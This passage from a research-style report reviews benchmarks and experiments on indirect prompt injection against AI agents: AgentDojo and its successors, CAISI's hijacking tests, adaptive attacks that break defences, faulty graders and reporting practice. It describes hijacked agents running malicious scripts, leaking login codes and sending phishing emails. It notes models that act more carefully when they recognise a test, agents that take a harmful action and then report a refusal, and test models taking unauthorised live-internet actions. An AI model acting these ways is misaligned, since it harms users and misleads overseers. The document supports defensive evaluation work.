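| PromptGuard2 (a detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

CaMeL and ProtectAI score very well in the last column, but the agent did almost no work with either. Usefulness under attack needs its own column because of defences like PromptGuard2, which discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, including the genuine information the agent needed.

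A low attack success rate can also reflect the agent's lack of skill. In the original AgentDojo tests, Command R+ had the lowest rate of ten models (about 1%) but completed only 25% of ordinary tasks. Weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, where attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. WASP's developers called the agents' protection "security by incompetence". Upgrading such an agent to a more capable model could remove this protection.

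### Harder tasks and more realistic workplaces

Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. This favours defences that hold the agent to its first plan. The outside text in AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction in that text.

AgentDyn addresses both weaknesses. Its 60 tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent must adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice to log in first. CaMeL scores zero because it fixes its plan before reading anything. Li and colleagues also took more care over where an attacker could write. AgentDojo places an injection in the main text of a harmless person's own website, whereas AgentDyn restricts it to an advertisement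 on the page.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI for tasks in which the agent must legitimately rely on outside text, such as for a payment detail or to choose between two actions. They tested Progent, a defence that applies rules to each tool call. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. It did little against injections that changed a detail, a condition or a calculation, because the rules allowed the resulting tool call. The agent using Progent also completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks. It finished in about 79% of the undefended agent's time, but only because it abandoned tasks early.

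Other suites test complete products. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imitates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, with the same tool interfaces that agents use on the real ones. It draws attackers' goals from over 60 written policies and regulations, and contains 3,876 attack tasks. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's toolkit, the most vulnerable tested, and more than 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most robust. The products ran on different models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the harness.

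Chen and colleagues also found that injections in tools and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads) worked more often than those in ordinary content such as mail. The original AgentDojo places injections only in tool results, so it does not test agents against hostile tool descriptions.

*INFUSE* (2026) runs each task with and without the attack, using a fresh container each time, to isolate the effect of the injection. Its graders don't count an agent as compromised just for noticing or quoting the injected text.

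None of these suites has fully replaced AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026) and *SecPO* (2026), both from the second half of that year, still use it alongside newer suites.

### CAISI's hijacking experiments

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. "Hijacking" is CAISI's term for an indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

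CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks. It then tested them on office tasks the attackers had not used. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's environment.

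CAISI then looked at five goals separately: sending a stranger a harmless email, running a malicious script, sending a stranger a login code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between goals. CAISI considered the script especially dangerous because the attack often worked and would let the attacker launch many other attacks.

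An average success rate also doesn't reflect how much a successful attack costs the victim. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and costs the victim $10 when it does, while another succeeds 5% of the time and costs $100,000. The expected loss per attempt is $9 for the first and $5,000 for the second.

Finally, CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It drew four lessons from the experiments:

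1. Researchers need to keep improving shared benchmarks. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added goals such as running malicious code and mass data theft, which the agent often carried out.
2. Tests have to adapt to the system under test, because a new model may resist old attacks and still have weaknesses of its own.
3. Results for individual tasks can reveal risks that an average hides.
4. Repeated attempts can give a more realistic estimate than a single one.

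*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the second lesson automatically. A language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and tries again, for a total of six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, the detector PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Against the filter DataFilter, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%. Adaptation made little difference against Progent, where 7.7% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

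Attack success also depended on how the user worded the request. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside text. "Deal with this ticket" is a request of the second kind. An injection can then look like ordinary task data, which a filter trained to recognise instructions tends to miss.

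Six rounds of automated rewriting is still a modest attack. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers who fully knew the defence and had access to the model's weights succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Few real attackers have that much access, so the true risk to a company probably lies between the results of these two kinds of test.

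### Ten attempts with a 10% chance each

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

As with Claude Opus 4.6, the formula overestimates the success rate CAISI measured. With a 57% chance of success per attempt, it predicts near certainty after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 80%, probably because some goals were much harder to achieve than others. Attackers also learn from failure, which raises their chances over time, while defenders may notice the failures and respond. The table uses an average chance of 10% in each case, and its other starting figures are invented.

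| What happens over ten attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 65% |
| Half of targets have a 20% chance per attempt, and half always resist | 45% |
| The attacker's chance rises by two percentage points after each failure | 88% |
| The company blocks the sender after three failed attempts | 27% |

A single-attempt rate of 10% can therefore correspond to very different risks. The last row is the most useful for the example company, because the company can influence how many tries a customer gets. To do so, it would need to detect failed attempts, and a determined attacker could still open a new account.

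### Which of the five defences have public tests?

Published evaluations cover prompt injection far better than they cover credentials or handoffs. The tests described below may not be the only public ones.

| Defence | Published test | What counts as failure | What these tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection defences | AgentDojo and its successors; CAISI's experiments | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | In AgentDojo, an injection that waits for a later task |
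| Guards | Liu's replay of harmless tool results; *StepGuard*; AutoDojo | The guard misses an attack or raises a false alarm | A company's own traffic, and how staff respond to alarms |
| Workspace policy | Progent on AgentDyn, AgentPI and AutoDojo; Yang and colleagues' test of automatic approval | A harmful action goes ahead, or the policy wrongly denies a legitimate one | Central rules that an organisation writes once for all its agents |
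| Brokered credentials | NVIDIA's attacks on several agents, with no success rates | A secret leaks, somebody uses a decoy credential, or a call avoids the broker | How often agents find and use credentials outside the broker |
| Handoff | Paul and Nandy's attacks on six agents | Relayed text makes an agent act outside its permitted scope | Newer models, adaptive attackers, and false claims that lose their source |

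Evaluating a guard or policy requires two error rates, one for harmful items it allows and one for legitimate items it blocks. *StepGuard* measures the effect of blocking indirectly, by placing a guard before each tool call and recording how many tasks the agent still completes. This shows how blocking affects the user, but not how many individual alarms were false. Liu's replay counts false alarms but doesn't show their effect on a live agent, which might recover from a blocked call.

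On AgentDyn, adding the policy defence Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 53.3% to 6.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to Progent's difficulty in choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, with mistakes building up over long tasks. Counting denied actions would make Progent look strict, even though many of the denials were wrong.

*guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy. That test also used Progent on AgentDojo, and the defence held against the single attack template tried. Ma and colleagues' experiment looks like a second such test, so the evidence is slightly better than *guardscope* suggests, but both tests are of Progent.

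The decoys and log comparisons that Hartman recommends for credentials could also serve as tests. Hartman also suggests "challenge approvals", harmless requests made to look suspicious, to check that approvers are paying attention. The draft gives no results for any of these. If a decoy is used, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but an untouched decoy doesn't prove that the real secrets are safe, since a thief may have found a real one first.

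Paul and Nandy's study measures relayed injection directly, but its definition of failure would miss the poisoned ticket. The billing agent is allowed to issue a $45 refund, so it stays within its scope even if it issues one for a false claim. A test for this attack would have to check whether the company owed the money.

### Old attacks and models that recognise tests

A benchmark stops being informative when every system does well on it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed AgentDojo's standard attack only 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect, even if it did nothing. Li and colleagues focused on older models because they think many newer ones have probably been trained on this widely used attack. A low rate may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle a new attack.

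Simple defences can also stop every attack in a benchmark. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a defence they had designed, in which a language model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. The researchers then tried a sequence of harder attacks on the Slack tasks, ending with one that adapted to the defence, and 30% succeeded. They reported that these attacks broke their defence, although it performed better than a competing one, PromptArmor. The attack success rate against PromptArmor rose from 8% on the standard attack to 75.5% on the full sequence.

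A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in real use. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites papers titled *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* and *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer*. If this happens with injections, published attack success rates would be too low. Simulated workplaces contain many clues that they are tests. AgentDojo represents websites as plain text and invents all its people and companies, while AgentDyn uses real web code and some real addresses, such as GitHub's official email address. More realism should make a test harder to recognise, but it can't show that the model didn't notice.

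### Faulty graders and simulated tools

Some published attack success rates reflect mistakes in the test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the attacker's tool. The benchmark's software added these tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark also gave full marks for usefulness to agents that called every available tool, even if they had accomplished nothing.

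Some errors in AgentDojo made agents appear less useful under attack than they were. In some cases the injection overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. One Slack check required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so it failed an agent that sent the right message plus another. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases, GPT-4o's measured usefulness under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, with no change to the agent.

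Chen and colleagues found that agents built with the OpenAI and Google toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A grader that read only the final answer would record a refusal, so DTap's graders inspect the state of each service. Wang and colleagues point out that checking the state may still miss an attack that achieves its purpose in a form the programmer didn't expect. CAISI has built AI tools that analyse transcripts of test runs, partly because models can cheat on such evaluations.

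Simulated tools leave out parts of the real system. In EchoLeak, data escaped when the employee's application loaded an image. A simulation that covered only Copilot's own tools would have missed the leak. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that environments in which a language model simulates the tools can't reproduce every outside effect.

Testing on live systems avoids this problem but can cause real harm. The same paper describes an Anthropic report on models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. Some of the test environments, run by another company, had internet access by mistake and others by design. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the incidents don't show how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

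### What a reported rate should include

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that security claims include both task performance and attack results, with the versions of the model and harness, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary. The other studies suggest some additions:

- **The attack and the benchmark version.** On GPT-4o, three older styles of injection succeeded between 4% and 6% of the time in AgentDojo, while Debenedetti and colleagues' own succeeded about 48% of the time. *SecPO* names its benchmark version, its fixed attack and the 80 pairs of tasks it used for adaptive attacks, so others can repeat the test.
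- **What the attacker knew.** Addressing GPT-4o by another model's name cut one attack's success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%. A report should also state what feedback the attacker received and how many revisions it allowed.
- **The unit and the number of attempts.** A rate per attempt can't be compared directly with a rate per task.
- **Results by task, with the number of cases.** AgentDojo's original 629 cases reuse the same 27 attacker goals, so they are not 629 independent trials. A margin of error that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow.
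- **Where each attack stopped.** *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a method that separates attacks the model refused, attacks that delivered part of their malicious content, attacks that another control blocked, and attacks that got through.

The last item matters to a company with several defences. If the assistant proposes a fraudulent refund and the refund limit blocks it, the attack fails, but the model has still followed the injection. Counting this only as a failed attack would hide how much the company depends on the limit. The company might then raise the limit, believing that the model was resisting such attacks on its own.
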